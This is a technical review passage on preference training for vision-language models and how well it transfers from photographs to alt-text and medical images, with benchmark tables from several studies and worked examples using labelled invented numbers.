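*MCM-DPO* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) studies the writing of alt-text, the short description that screen-reading software gives blind users in place of an image. This task involves a criterion shift because good alt-text is brief and fits the post around the picture, whereas captioning models tend to produce long descriptions. LLaVA-1.6, a later version of LLaVA, scored 40 on Pinterest images by CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human-written text. SFT on 202,000 examples of alt-text raised the score to 98 with the encoder frozen and to 99 with it trainable. Since training the encoder made so little difference, most of the gap seems to have come from not knowing what to write, rather than from how well the encoder processed the picture.

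A small example with invented numbers shows how much harm a changed criterion can do. Suppose a reward model has only one feature to go on, namely which of two answers is more detailed, and that photograph annotators prefer the more detailed answer in 70 per cent of pairs. In the Bradley-Terry model, the weight $w$ on detail then satisfies

$$\sigma(w) = 0.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

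Now suppose radiologists, who have to find the one important sentence quickly, prefer the more detailed answer in only 30 per cent of pairs. The reward model still scores the more detailed answer higher every time, so it agrees with the radiologists in 30 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Training on the radiologists' own choices would have produced a weight of −0.85 on detail.

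A real reward model also responds to correctness, which can hide the problem. Suppose correctness carries more weight than detail. In 60 per cent of the radiologists' pairs, one answer is right and the other wrong, and the reward model and the radiologists both choose the right one. In the other 40 per cent the answers are equally correct, and the radiologists prefer the more detailed one 30 per cent of the time, as before. Overall agreement is

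$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.72$$

The reward model is still worse than chance whenever the answers are equally correct, even though that result looks respectable. Criterion shift predicts that errors will be concentrated in these cases, and a better encoder would not remove them.

### Annotators may not see which answer is right

Annotators need no expertise to check whether a photograph shows two dogs, but some questions about photographs are harder, such as whether a mushroom is edible. Annotators who can't tell may judge the answers by how confident they sound.

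Suppose, again with invented numbers, that annotators can check 90 per cent of the pairs and choose the more confident answer in the other 10 per cent. A reward model can fit both habits by relying on visual evidence when it has some and on confidence when it has none. It would score very well on photographs. On X-rays, where it may have little usable evidence, it could judge nearly every pair by confidence, a rule it learned from a tenth of the data.

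The problem grows if developers ask the laypeople who labelled photographs to label specialist images too, because these annotators may all make the same mistakes. A reward model trained on their labels could then predict lay annotators' choices very well but experts' choices badly.

Experts can disagree with lay annotators' labels because the annotators lack the facts or because the two groups want different things from an answer (criterion shift). To tell these causes apart, researchers could give the lay annotators a radiologist's reading of each X-ray and ask them to choose again. Their choices should move towards the experts' if they had only lacked the facts, but the disagreement should remain if the criteria differ.

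### The pairs may teach a shortcut

When the chosen answers in a dataset share some feature of wording, a model can learn the wording and ignore the image. In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) measured how far chosen and rejected answers differ in several preference datasets, and built VaPR, a dataset of 30,000 pairs designed to avoid such cues. GPT-4o edited a correct answer so that only the relevant fact became wrong, for example by changing four planes in the sky to six. A longer rejected answer might also say that each plane leaves a white trail, and the model could then learn from the added text instead of the number.

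| Dataset | Word edits between the two answers | Average difference in length | Pairs in which the rejected answer is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 tokens | 79% |
| POVID | 30 | 16 tokens | 76% |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 tokens | 59% |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 tokens | 55% |
| CSR, a dataset that a model generates and scores itself | 97 | 27 tokens | 62% |

Word edits are the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one answer into the other. Longer answers allow more edits, so the column partly reflects length. VaPR's differences are clearly the smallest, but its rejected answers are longer in 79 per cent of pairs, usually by about one token, so always picking the shorter answer would be right almost four times in five. A one-token difference is a faint cue, but its direction is as consistent as in POVID.

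During DPO on POVID, the model soon ranked every training pair correctly, while on VaPR its accuracy rose gradually. Wadhawan and colleagues suggest that the model trained on POVID was relying on length and style. That is plausible, though POVID's errors might simply be easier to spot.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested this more directly by removing the images. They trained separate reward models on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. These averaged 91.4 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs from the dataset each was trained on. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered that average by only 1.2 points. On POVID, a reward model trained and tested without images chose correctly 99.5 per cent of the time. The hallucinations inserted into POVID's rejected answers often add details that nobody asked for, so a model can reject such answers without information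 from the image. Balancing answer lengths lowered the text-only accuracy only slightly, so length was not the only cue.

When Li, Wen and colleagues tested each reward model on the two datasets it wasn't trained on, average accuracy fell to 68.1 per cent, and the POVID model's accuracy fell as low as 47.8 per cent, which is below chance. All three datasets consist mainly of general images, so this failure can occur even without a move to specialised images such as X-rays. When the researchers gave more weight in training to pairs that a text-only model got wrong, accuracy on the other datasets rose to 78.5 per cent, so at least part of the problem can be fixed without any data from the new domain.

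If a model relies on a text shortcut, its rankings should stay the same when the image is removed or swapped. Transfer should then depend more on how the answers are worded than on what the images show. For example, a reward model that penalises long answers would seem to transfer well to medical images if radiologists also happened to prefer short answers.

### Checking the image may be a general habit

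The case for transfer begins with where hallucinations come from. A vision-language model answers partly from the image and partly from what usually goes together in text, where motorcycles tend to have riders. As a simplification, write the log-odds that the model reports something as present as

$$\text{log-odds} = a\,e + b$$

Here $e$ is the evidence from the encoder, $b$ is the language model's prior, and $a$ is the weight the language model gives to the evidence. Suppose, with invented values, that $e = -1$ and $b = 1.5$ for the parked motorcycle. With $a = 1$, the log-odds are +0.5 and the model's answer is that there is a rider. Pairs that differ only in a visible fact raise $a$. With $a = 2$, the log-odds are −0.5 and the answer changes to no rider.

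If the same $a$ applied to X-rays, it would also correct a model's bias towards reporting a fracture because the question mentioned one, even without training on medical pairs. Whether it does apply is an open question. In the formula, no value of $a$ helps when $e$ is zero.

Training could also lower $b$, making the model say "no" more often to everything. This is hard to distinguish from better checking on a test that mostly penalises invented objects. Wadhawan and colleagues examined yes-or-no answers on NaturalBench, which pairs images that call for opposite answers. Training on VaPR made models say "yes" less often, and some ended up saying "no" more often than "yes". Scores improved, so the models weren't just saying "no" more often, but the overshoot suggests that $b$ moved as well as $a$. On X-rays, a lower $b$ would mean fewer invented fractures and more missed ones.

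Fu and colleagues target $a$ more directly by adding comparisons in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. The model has to make the answer more probable given the right image than given a noisy version of that image. It can't rely on wording to do this, because the wording is identical in both cases. Their full method, MCM-DPO, uses seven kinds of comparison that vary the answer, the image, the surrounding post or a combination of these.

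A test within medicine is less encouraging. Jeddi and colleagues trained models on one task at a time, using reinforcement learning with checkable answers rather than preference pairs. Training on abdominal organs seen from one angle often improved answers about the same organs seen from other angles, but there was almost no transfer to other kinds of medical image, such as pathology slides. Naming organs is a narrow task, so more varied preference pairs could still teach a habit that carries over. But the result shows that a model can get better at reading one kind of image without getting better at reading another. *Improving Medical Visual Reinforcement Fine-Tuning via Perception and Reasoning Augmentation* (2026) also found notable gaps after reinforcement learning on medical images, and concluded that both perception and reasoning needed to improve.

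Jeddi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at giving right answers that it already gives occasionally. They sampled 16 answers to each question and counted a success if at least one was right. The success rate on this measure set an upper limit on the gains from training. It can be misleadingly high for multiple-choice questions, because blind guessing among eight options would succeed at least once in 16 tries with probability $1 - (7/8)^{16} \approx 0.88$. Still, the argument suggests that a habit of checking could help on questions that the model can already answer some of the time.

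### Preference training may improve the encoder

If preference training changes the encoder, its benefits might reach images that the pairs never covered. The best evidence for this is *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, in which Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) built vision-language models of several sizes and trained each one further on the same 20,000 preference pairs, with either SFT or DPO. This training could change every part of the model, including the encoder.

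The comparison of DPO and SFT covered 16 benchmarks in four groups. In one of the mid-sized models, DPO beat SFT by 4.2 points on charts and text in images, by 2.4 points on tests of close visual inspection, and by about 0.3 points on questions that depend mainly on knowledge. One would expect this pattern if DPO improved the model's vision more than its knowledge.

Song and colleagues also tested the visual part of the trained models on its own. In one comparison, a linear probe on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, reached 50.5 per cent accuracy after DPO and 48.5 per cent after SFT. DPO also did better when a small classifier labelled what each patch of a scene showed. The researchers found similar differences with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question.

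A likely reason is that the two answers in a pair often agree on most things. If they differ only in the colour of the curtains, comparing them singles out the curtains. Visualisations of the training signal fit this explanation. DPO concentrated the signal on the parts of the image relevant to the question, while SFT scattered it more. Both methods spread the signal out when the instruction was to describe the whole photograph.

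The researchers froze the improved encoders and built new models around them. With one original encoder, the new model averaged 52.4 points. With the SFT version of that encoder it averaged 54.6, and with the DPO version 55.6. SFT doesn't involve comparing answers, so about two-thirds of the improvement came without any such comparison.

The comparison also has some limits that matter for transfer:

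- The benchmarks cover photographs, documents, charts and diagrams, with no dedicated medical or egocentric test, and both tests of the detached encoder used everyday images.
- The pairs came from MMPR, which already includes document and science questions, so the gain on charts is not evidence of transfer from photographs.
- DPO had two answers to learn from and SFT had one. When the researchers kept only pairs with short chosen answers, DPO's average advantage in a small model shrank from 1.9 points to 0.8.

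The alt-text study separates the effect of the encoder more directly. Fu and colleagues either froze or trained the encoder in each of two stages, SFT and preference training. The table gives CIDEr scores on images from two platforms:

| Encoder during SFT | Encoder during preference training | DPO, Pinterest | DPO, Twitter | MCM-DPO, Pinterest | MCM-DPO, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Frozen | 153.1 | 151.4 | 187.0 | 151.6 |
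| Frozen | Trained | 147.1 | 151.0 | 184.8 | 153.1 |
| Trained | Frozen | 155.3 | 144.7 | 206.0 | 157.2 |
| Trained | Trained | 157.7 | 146.3 | 208.0 | 158.7 |

With ordinary DPO, unfreezing the vision encoder during preference training changed the CIDEr score by between −6.1 and +2.4 points, with no consistent direction. MCM-DPO benefited from a trainable encoder, but almost all of the gain came from training it during SFT. Human judges preferred the model whose encoder was trained in both stages to the one whose encoder stayed frozen in 32 per cent of comparisons, and the reverse in 11 per cent. Because the two models differed in both stages, this result can't show whether preference training contributed to the difference. CIDEr is also an indirect test of better vision, because it measures overlap with human wording.

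When Jeddi and colleagues probed encoders on medical images, they found a small and uneven effect. The encoder of QoQ-Med, a medical model trained with reinforcement learning, beat the general model's encoder on nine of the 12 tasks and did worse on three, for an average gain of 1.2 points. OctoMed's encoder gained 3.8 points on average and did worse on none. Song and colleagues found the opposite order, but QoQ-Med and OctoMed learned from different data, so the difference between them may not come from the training method. Both models also trained on medical images, so these results don't show how training on photograph pairs would affect an encoder's ability to represent X-rays.

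### Which results would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would train two copies of a model on the same preference pairs built on photographs, one with the encoder frozen and one with it trainable, and then run linear probes on X-rays. If preference training improves the encoder generally, the trainable copy's probe scores should rise, and its answers should improve more than the frozen copy's. If both copies' answers improve equally, the improvement comes from the language model or the connector.

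Researchers could test whether the language model has learned to check the image by asking it the same question about matched X-rays, one with a fracture and one without. If the model now relies more on the image, its answers to the two should differ more than before. If it has only become more cautious, it will say "no" more often to both. If it relies on wording, it will keep ranking two written answers in the same order when the X-rays are swapped. The test should include fractures that a probe can detect and that the model sometimes reports correctly, since checking the image can't help with other fractures.

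The photograph pairs also need a control. Researchers could rewrite the rejected answers to match the chosen ones in style and length, so that neither is consistently longer, and repeat the training. If the improvement on X-rays disappears, it came from the wording. If it remains with a frozen encoder, and the answers change appropriately when the X-rays are swapped, the best explanation is that the model learned a general habit of checking its answers against the image. Radiologists might still dislike those answers. Having them compare equally correct answers would show whether they prefer different qualities from those the photograph pairs reward.

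## What happens on other images after a model is aligned on photographs?

When a model is trained on preference pairs built mostly on photographs, its scores on science questions, documents and college exam questions usually rise or fall by about three points or less. Some models have lost far more than that on photographs themselves after preference training. These results don't show that photograph pairs either harm a model's performance on unfamiliar images or help it read scans. None of the studies below trained a model on photograph pairs alone and then either had doctors judge its answers about medical images or tested it on egocentric video.

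### The VLFeedback comparison

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model from 2023, on VLFeedback and compared the result with three models aligned mainly on everyday photographs. They tested each model on MMMU, MathVista and MMHal-Bench before and after its preference training. MMMU has college-level questions in six disciplines, including science and medicine, about images such as charts, maps, diagrams and chemical structures. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about figures and pictures. MMHal-Bench, by Sun and colleagues, tests for hallucination on photographs, and a higher score means less of it.

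| Preference data | Starting model | MMMU | MathVista | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | LLaVA-SFT | 33.1 → 30.6 | 25.2 → 25.0 | 1.76 → 2.05 |
| POVID | LLaVA-1.5 | 35.3 → 34.0 | 26.7 → 26.1 | 2.42 → 2.69 |
| HA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5 | 35.3 → 34.9 | 26.7 → 26.6 | 2.42 → 2.24 |
| VLFeedback | Qwen-VL-Chat | 35.9 → 37.4 | 40.0 → 42.5 | 2.89 → 3.02 |

Training on any of the three narrower datasets lowered scores on both MMMU and MathVista, while training on the broader one, VLFeedback, raised both. Li and colleagues credit VLFeedback's wide coverage. Their model's results on MME, a test made up of many small tasks, fit that explanation. It gained more on reading text and code than on recognising colours and positions, and about a sixth of VLFeedback's questions concern images with a lot of text. Li and colleagues also write that the three narrower methods all reduce hallucination,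 but HA-DPO's score on MMHal-Bench got worse.

These figures come from older models, all of which answered only about a third of the MMMU questions correctly. In *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured a score of 57.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a later model of similar size, before any extra alignment. Alignment may raise or lower a weak model's score for reasons that don't apply to a strong one.

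### How many answers changed

Li and colleagues write that they used MMMU's 150-question development split, but their scores don't fit 150 questions. A model could score 32.7 (49 right) or 33.3 (50 right), but not 33.1. Every MMMU score in the table fits the 900-question validation split, so they almost certainly used that one.

The number of questions matters because a score on a limited sample is uncertain. If a model would answer a share $p$ of all such questions correctly, the standard error of its score on $n$ questions is

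$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.35$, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points for 150 questions and 1.6 points for 900. On 900 questions, the model trained on LLaVA-RLHF got 23 fewer right than before training. The POVID model got 12 fewer right, the HA-DPO model 4 fewer, and the VLFeedback model 14 more.

Because each model answered the same questions before and after training, the uncertainty of the change depends on how many answers switched between right and wrong. If $b$ answers went from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the standard error of the change is roughly

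$$\text{SE}_{\text{change}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

If 90 of the 900 answers switched, the standard error is about 1.05 points and the LLaVA-RLHF drop is 2.4 times as large, which would be unusual by chance. If 180 switched, the standard error is 1.5 points and the drop is only 1.7 times as large. The totals alone don't show which case applies. The other three changes are less than 1.5 standard errors even if only 90 answers switched, so chance could easily explain them.

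VLFeedback's gain on MMMU also did not recur when Li and colleagues used the dataset to train two versions of LLaVA-Next, a later LLaVA model. One fell from 37.0 to 36.9, a difference of one question, and the other from 34.0 to 33.1, or eight questions. MathVista rose by 1.1 and 0.7 points. Li and colleagues suggest that MMMU depends heavily on what the language model already knows, and that differences between language models could explain the drop. If so, this could equally explain the drops after training on photographs.

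### More than the images differed

The four datasets also differ in size and in who or what labelled them, from 10,000 human comparisons in LLaVA-RLHF to almost 400,000 AI-labelled pairs in VLFeedback. The starting models and training methods differ too.

Dataset size alone could explain part of the result. When Li and colleagues trained on less than a fifth of VLFeedback, their model's scores hardly changed. On MM-Vet, which uses open-ended questions that combine skills such as recognition, reading and arithmetic, the model scored 45.1 with a fifth of the data and 49.9 with all of it. A fifth of VLFeedback is about 16,000 questions, more than in all of LLaVA-RLHF.

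Changing the labels or the training method can also turn a gain into a loss, even when the images come from the same collection. Li and colleagues kept VLFeedback's images and answers but always marked the longest answer as the better one, and the resulting model did worse overall than the model they started from. In another experiment, they used SFT on GPT-4V's answers from the same dataset, and scores on MMMU and MathVista fell.

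Two experiments compared preference datasets of equal size, with opposite results. In one, Li and colleagues compared the 1,400 pairs of RLHF-V with 1,400 pairs from VLFeedback. Training on the VLFeedback pairs improved scores on MM-Vet and the perception part of MME. Training on the RLHF-V pairs reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores on MM-Vet and the cognition part of MME, which covers common sense, arithmetic, translation and code.

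In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on about 10,000 pairs from each of two datasets. GQA tests reasoning about everyday scenes, and SEED-Bench has 14,000 multiple-choice questions on a range of visual skills.

| Test | Before | After VLFeedback sample | After LLaVA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.0 | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| SEED-Bench | 66.1 | 63.5 | 64.5 |
| MME, perception | 1510.7 | 1368.5 | 1415.9 |
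| MME, cognition | 307.5 | 294.2 | 343.9 |

With the same starting model and number of pairs, the broader dataset did worse on all four tests. The human-labelled pairs, based on photographs, raised the cognition score, although several of the cognition tasks use images of sums, code or Chinese text. Li and colleagues found the same split in the released models, where LLaVA-RLHF and POVID raised the cognition score and lowered the perception score. This is the opposite of what we would expect if photograph pairs helped only with photographs.

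### Later tests on science, documents and exams

Wang and colleagues trained two models on several published datasets, using the same settings each time. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) compared various published methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Context Blindness in DPO*. The table shows the results for four datasets of mostly everyday images. OCRBench covers text in scenes and documents, ScienceQA has school science questions (here only those with images), and TextVQA has questions about text in photographs.

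| Test | Starting model | Before | RLHF-V | RLAIF-V | POVID | HA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.3 | 36.7 | 36.8 | – | – |
| MMMU | Qwen2-VL-7B | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.8 | – | – |
| OCRBench | Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.3 | 86.4 | – | – |
| ScienceQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.8 | – | 68.2 | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| TextVQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.2 | – | 55.1 | 56.6 | 56.7 |

The earlier drop on MMMU did not recur consistently. LLaVA-1.5 gained about half a point, or three to four questions, while Qwen2-VL stayed level or lost eight questions. Qwen2-VL's ability to read documents hardly changed, but it lost more on MM-Vet's open-ended questions, where RLHF-V lowered its score from 63.1 to 60.4 and RLAIF-V to 58.2. VLFeedback, despite its variety, also lowered that score, to 60.6.

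Training on each of the three datasets raised scores on ScienceQA, whose questions often come with diagrams, and lowered them on TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs. If performance simply fell as images became less like the training images, we would expect the opposite. The ScienceQA gains are the best sign of data transfer in these results, but they don't prove that the models read diagrams better, because a model can also improve on multiple-choice questions by using knowledge it already had or by following the answer format more reliably.

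The loss on TextVQA is avoidable. When Ko and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on a different set of pairs about invented objects, the TextVQA score stayed at 58.2 and the ScienceQA score rose to 69.3. With Qwen2-VL-2B, a newer model, ordinary DPO cut the share of answers with invented objects on Object HalBench from 16.1 to 6.0 per cent, while the ScienceQA and TextVQA scores changed by no more than 0.2 points.

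RLAIF-V does not appear to have taught LLaVA-1.5 a general habit of checking the image. According to Ko and colleagues, it cut the share of the model's answers with invented objects from 52.7 to 7.8 per cent on Object HalBench. But the model's accuracy fell from 46.9 to 35.4 per cent on HallusionBench, which tests for hallucination with closely matched images and questions. A general habit of checking should have improved that score too. Wang and colleagues found a much smaller fall on HallusionBench, from 25.9 to 24.6, using their own training run and a different way of scoring the test.

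Reducing invented objects doesn't have to lower accuracy on other tests. C-DPO, a method that adds a helpful caption to the input during training, reduced invented objects almost as much as the best method in the comparison, and accuracy on HallusionBench rose slightly, to 47.5 per cent. Still, a ninefold drop in invented objects brought a gain of only 0.6 points on HallusionBench. What the model learned seems to have helped mostly with describing photographs.

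None of these tests is specifically medical. MMMU includes health and medicine questions, but its total score could rise while the score on those questions falls, or the reverse. Most of the tests also use questions with short, known answers, whereas a radiologist might want a full description with the important finding first, so a model could keep its MMMU score and still write worse reports.

### The largest losses are on photographs

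Wang and colleagues found the largest drop on everyday scenes. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLFeedback lowered its score on POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects in COCO photographs, from 84.8 to 74.8. The same training raised its scores on four other tests, by 6.1 points on HallusionBench, 3.6 on MM-Vet, 1.1 on MMStar (a general test) and 0.5 on MMMU.

A ten-point loss on such easy questions is serious, though it seems to depend on the model and the training run. Qwen2-VL lost only 1.5 points on POPE after the same training. In the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, training on a sample of 10,000 VLFeedback pairs lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by 1.2 points. The loss may come from a change in how readily the model answers "yes", which could lower its score on POPE and raise it on another yes-or-no test.

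Qiu and colleagues report an even larger loss with BPO, a dataset of 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers were generated from weakened images or contain deliberate errors. DPO on this dataset lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on GQA from 62.0 to 45.3. They argue that the model trains too much on pairs that are easy to tell apart and learns too little from the difficult ones.

Their remedy, DA-DPO, uses two existing models to estimate how easy each pair is. CLIP measures how much better the chosen answer matches the image than the rejected one, and a vision-language model measures how much more probability it assigns to the chosen answer. If these differences are large, DA-DPO uses a larger $\beta$ for that pair, which keeps the model closer to its starting point and gives hard pairs relatively more influence.

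Training with DA-DPO, which weights the preference pairs differently, gave a GQA score of 59.8, compared with 45.3 for the ordinary run. Discarding the easiest half of the pairs gave 56.3. DA-DPO and the ordinary run used the same pairs, so most of the drop in score came from how the training weighted them and not from what the images showed.

In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, LLaVA-RLHF lowered the model's score by 1.3 points on GQA and 1.6 on SEED-Bench. The drops on MMMU in the older comparison were between 0.4 and 2.5 points. If an aligned model loses about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones, its lower scores on scientific or medical questions are more likely to come from preference training making it slightly worse in general than from the change of image type.

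### Whether mixing domains helps

If preference pairs built on photographs don't reliably help on other kinds of images, a developer could add pairs from the target domain to the training data. The model might then learn what makes one response better than another in each domain, or the domains' criteria might conflict.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, studied this in a federated setting, where organisations such as hospitals train a model together without sharing their raw data. They split preference pairs from VLFeedback and POVID into three parts: 6,798 about detailed description, 5,861 about medical images and 13,770 about reading text. They trained a separate reward model on each part, then trained a small network, called a router, to choose which reward model should score a given answer.

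Lu and colleagues used these scores for reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 5,000 questions drawn equally from the three parts. An AI judge rated the final answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. The table gives the average ratings when all the reward models had the same design:

| Source of the reward | Medical | Reading text | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward model trained on one part | 8.00 | 8.69 | 8.00 |
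| One reward model trained on all parts pooled | 6.94 | 8.62 | 7.40 |
| One reward model made by averaging parameters | 8.25 | 9.05 | 8.08 |
| Router choosing among three reward models | 8.58 | 9.06 | 8.15 |

Pooling appears harmful, especially for medical images. Lu and colleagues argue that a single reward model can receive conflicting signals when it learns from several domains at once. But the model in the third row is also a single reward model that draws on all three parts. It was built by training copies separately and repeatedly averaging their parameters, and its result came close to the router's. Conflict between domains therefore can't be the whole explanation for the poor result with pooled data.

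The pooled model's score is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues report a faithfulness score of 6.18 for its medical answers in their main results, but 8.30 in their more detailed results. The three detailed ratings average 8.04 for medical images, 8.92 for reading text and 8.17 for description. With these averages, the router's lead shrinks to about half a point on medical images and disappears on description.

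The same single-part reward model gave the best answers in all three domains, which favours transfer. Since it came from only one of them, it must have worked better in the other two than their own reward models did. Its training pairs may have taught a more general criterion, or the other two models may have trained less well.

The study can't show whether alignment improved the medical answers, because it has no score for Qwen2.5-VL before alignment. GPT-4V produced the medical labels and another AI judge gave the final ratings, so AI systems decided what counted as a good medical answer in both steps.

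Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, varied the training data of a reward model, though they divided it by type of input, such as text or images, and not by what the images showed. They then measured how often the model gave the right verdict on two answers, with a tie as a third option:

| Training data | Questions about images | Questions about video |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.9% | 61.0% |
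| Text pairs only | 54.7% | 66.4% |
| Pairs about images | 59.6% | 66.8% |
| Everything | 60.2% | 68.9% |

Preference pairs about still images raised accuracy on video by almost six points, but text-only pairs raised it by nearly as much. Most of the gain may therefore have come from learning what makes a good answer in general, rather than from interpreting images better. Adding variety can also lower accuracy. A reward model trained only to compare generated pictures and videos scored 45.8 per cent on questions about images, below the starting model.

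The training data also included pairs with a written criterion, such as a particular user's wishes. When Jin and colleagues left these out, accuracy on images fell from 60.2 to 49.8 per cent. Their test states a criterion for each comparison, so the drop is partly due to less practice with that format. The result still suggests that a developer could handle some criterion shift by giving the reward model a written criterion, instead of relying on it to infer one from the mix of pairs.

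Preference data drawn from a broad mixture of sources can improve many scores at once. Zhang and colleagues applied their training method to the MM-RLHF dataset, tested the results on 27 benchmarks, and report an average gain of 11 per cent in conversational ability and 57 per cent less unsafe behaviour. But MM-RLHF already contains charts, mathematics and medical images, so gains on such material would not be evidence that preference pairs built on photographs generalise to it.

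The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' own dataset. Its 89,000 pairs draw on photographs, science questions, charts and documents. A model labelled them by checking each answer against a reference answer. Training on these pairs improved Qwen2-VL on all nine tests, including MMMU (by 0.8 points), OCRBench (by 1.1) and POPE (by 1.0). The gains could come from the mix of images or from the more reliable labels.

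The benefit also depended on the model. When Wang and colleagues trained the older LLaVA-1.5 on the full dataset, its performance got worse. It improved only after they removed examples with answers longer than 150 words. They suspect the model's low-resolution image encoder couldn't pick up the details those answers described.

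## Do preference training methods work on medical images?

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a small cloudy patch, which radiologists call an opacity, in the lower lobe of the left lung. There is no fluid around the lungs, or in medical terms no pleural effusion. A ten-word report can state both facts correctly, and changing a single word can make it wrong:

| What is wrong | Report |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Small opacity in the left lower lobe. No pleural effusion. |
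| Side | Small opacity in the right lower lobe. No pleural effusion. |
| Location | Small opacity in the left upper lobe. No pleural effusion. |
| Severity | Large opacity in the left lower lobe. No pleural effusion. |
| Absence of a finding | Small opacity in the left lower lobe. Small pleural effusion. |

Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, use the confusion of left and right to explain why medicine is hard for preference training. If a ten-word report says "right" instead of "left" but is otherwise correct, a program that grades reports by word overlap would give it 90 per cent. A reworded report such as "Faint shadowing at the base of the left lung, pleural spaces clear" would score much lower, although it means nearly the same as the correct one.

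Photograph data contains little that corresponds to the last row. People rarely describe a street by listing what isn't there, but ruling out a pleural effusion is part of reading a chest X-ray.

Preference training methods developed on photographs improve small medical models when the training pairs are medical. But in the most careful comparison, the resulting models answered questions no better on average than models trained only to imitate the correct answers. The gains were clearer when the two answers in each pair differed only in a medical fact.

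### Nine methods compared with imitation

Kim and colleagues started with LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, two models of about seven billion parameters already trained on large amounts of medical material. They drew 10,000 instructions from each model's training data. One copy of each model went through further SFT on these examples, and nine other copies learned from preference pairs built from them, each by a different method. They tuned the training settings for SFT and DPO separately.

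Most of the methods use the dataset's reference answer as the chosen answer. The table shows what each method uses as the rejected answer, and the percentage of questions the models answered correctly after training. The percentages are averages over VQA-RAD and SLAKE, which ask about radiology images, and PathVQA, which covers pathology.

| Training | What the model learns to reject | LLaVA-Med | HuatuoGPT-Vision |
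|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.7 | 49.1 |
| SFT | – | 41.0 | 51.9 |
| Text-Hallu | The reference answer with errors inserted by GPT-4o | 41.3 | 53.2 |
| Text-Hallu + NLL | The same | 42.0 | 51.7 |
| Text-Noise | The model's own answer to a noisy image | 39.0 | 51.1 |
| Text-Noise + NLL | The same | 40.6 | 52.4 |
| IRPO | The one of its own 20 answers that overlaps least with the reference | 39.0 | 52.7 |
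| Image-Noise | The reference answer with a noisy image | 40.0 | 49.6 |
| Image-ROI | The reference answer with noise over the relevant region | 41.0 | 52.4 |
| mDPO | An answer to a cropped image, and the cropped image itself | 41.9 | 50.9 |
| MMedPO | GPT-4o's errors, with noise over the relevant region | 40.1 | 51.8 |

"NLL" marks an extra term that directly raises the probability of the reference answer. IRPO also includes such a term, but its chosen answer is whichever of the model's own answers overlaps most with the reference.

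Every method improved on the starting model, so the methods transfer in a weak sense. But the nine methods averaged 40.5 per cent on LLaVA-Med and 51.8 per cent on HuatuoGPT-Vision, both slightly below SFT. Only Text-Hallu beat SFT on both models. The largest lead over SFT was 1.0 point on LLaVA-Med and 1.3 points on HuatuoGPT-Vision, from a different method each time. These leads are probably partly luck, since each is the best of nine results. GPT-4.1, a general OpenAI model, scored 58.1 per cent on the same questions.

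LLaVA-Med was also easier to overtrain with preference methods than with SFT. After five passes through the data instead of three, all nine preference-trained versions scored between 33 and 39 per cent, no better than the starting model, while SFT reached 42 per cent. HuatuoGPT-Vision did not show this collapse.

### Captions and reports

Kim and colleagues also had the models write captions for 164 varied medical images from AMBOSS, a question bank for medical exams, and reports on 1,031 chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection. To grade them, they split each reference text into single statements and had GPT-4o check each statement against the model's text. Suppose a reference contains ten statements, and the model's text fully supports one, partly supports two, contradicts two and is silent on five. Partial support counts half, so

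$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 + 2 \times 0.5}{10} = 20\%, \qquad \text{contradiction} = \frac{2}{10} = 20\%$$

The results for LLaVA-Med varied a great deal:

| Training | Captions: completeness | Captions: contradiction | Reports: completeness | Reports: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 19.6% | 15.8% | 11.9% |
| SFT | 9.7% | 20.4% | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| Text-Hallu | 12.2% | 13.9% | 11.0% | 12.4% |
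| Image-Noise | 8.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.8% |
| IRPO | 9.1% | 19.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| MMedPO | 11.4% | 12.8% | 10.8% | 12.7% |

Text-Hallu improved the captions but made the reports less complete, while IRPO improved the reports but did not improve the captions. Seven of the nine methods lowered the completeness of LLaVA-Med's reports. With HuatuoGPT-Vision, no method changed report completeness by as much as a point.

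Kim and colleagues conclude that the gains are unstable and marginal. This is fair for the completeness of captions, but the results for contradictions look more promising. Across the two models, preference training led to fewer contradictions than SFT in 14 of 18 cases, as one would hope from methods designed to reduce hallucination. For example, Image-Noise halved the contradictions in LLaVA-Med's captions, although those captions also covered slightly less of the reference.

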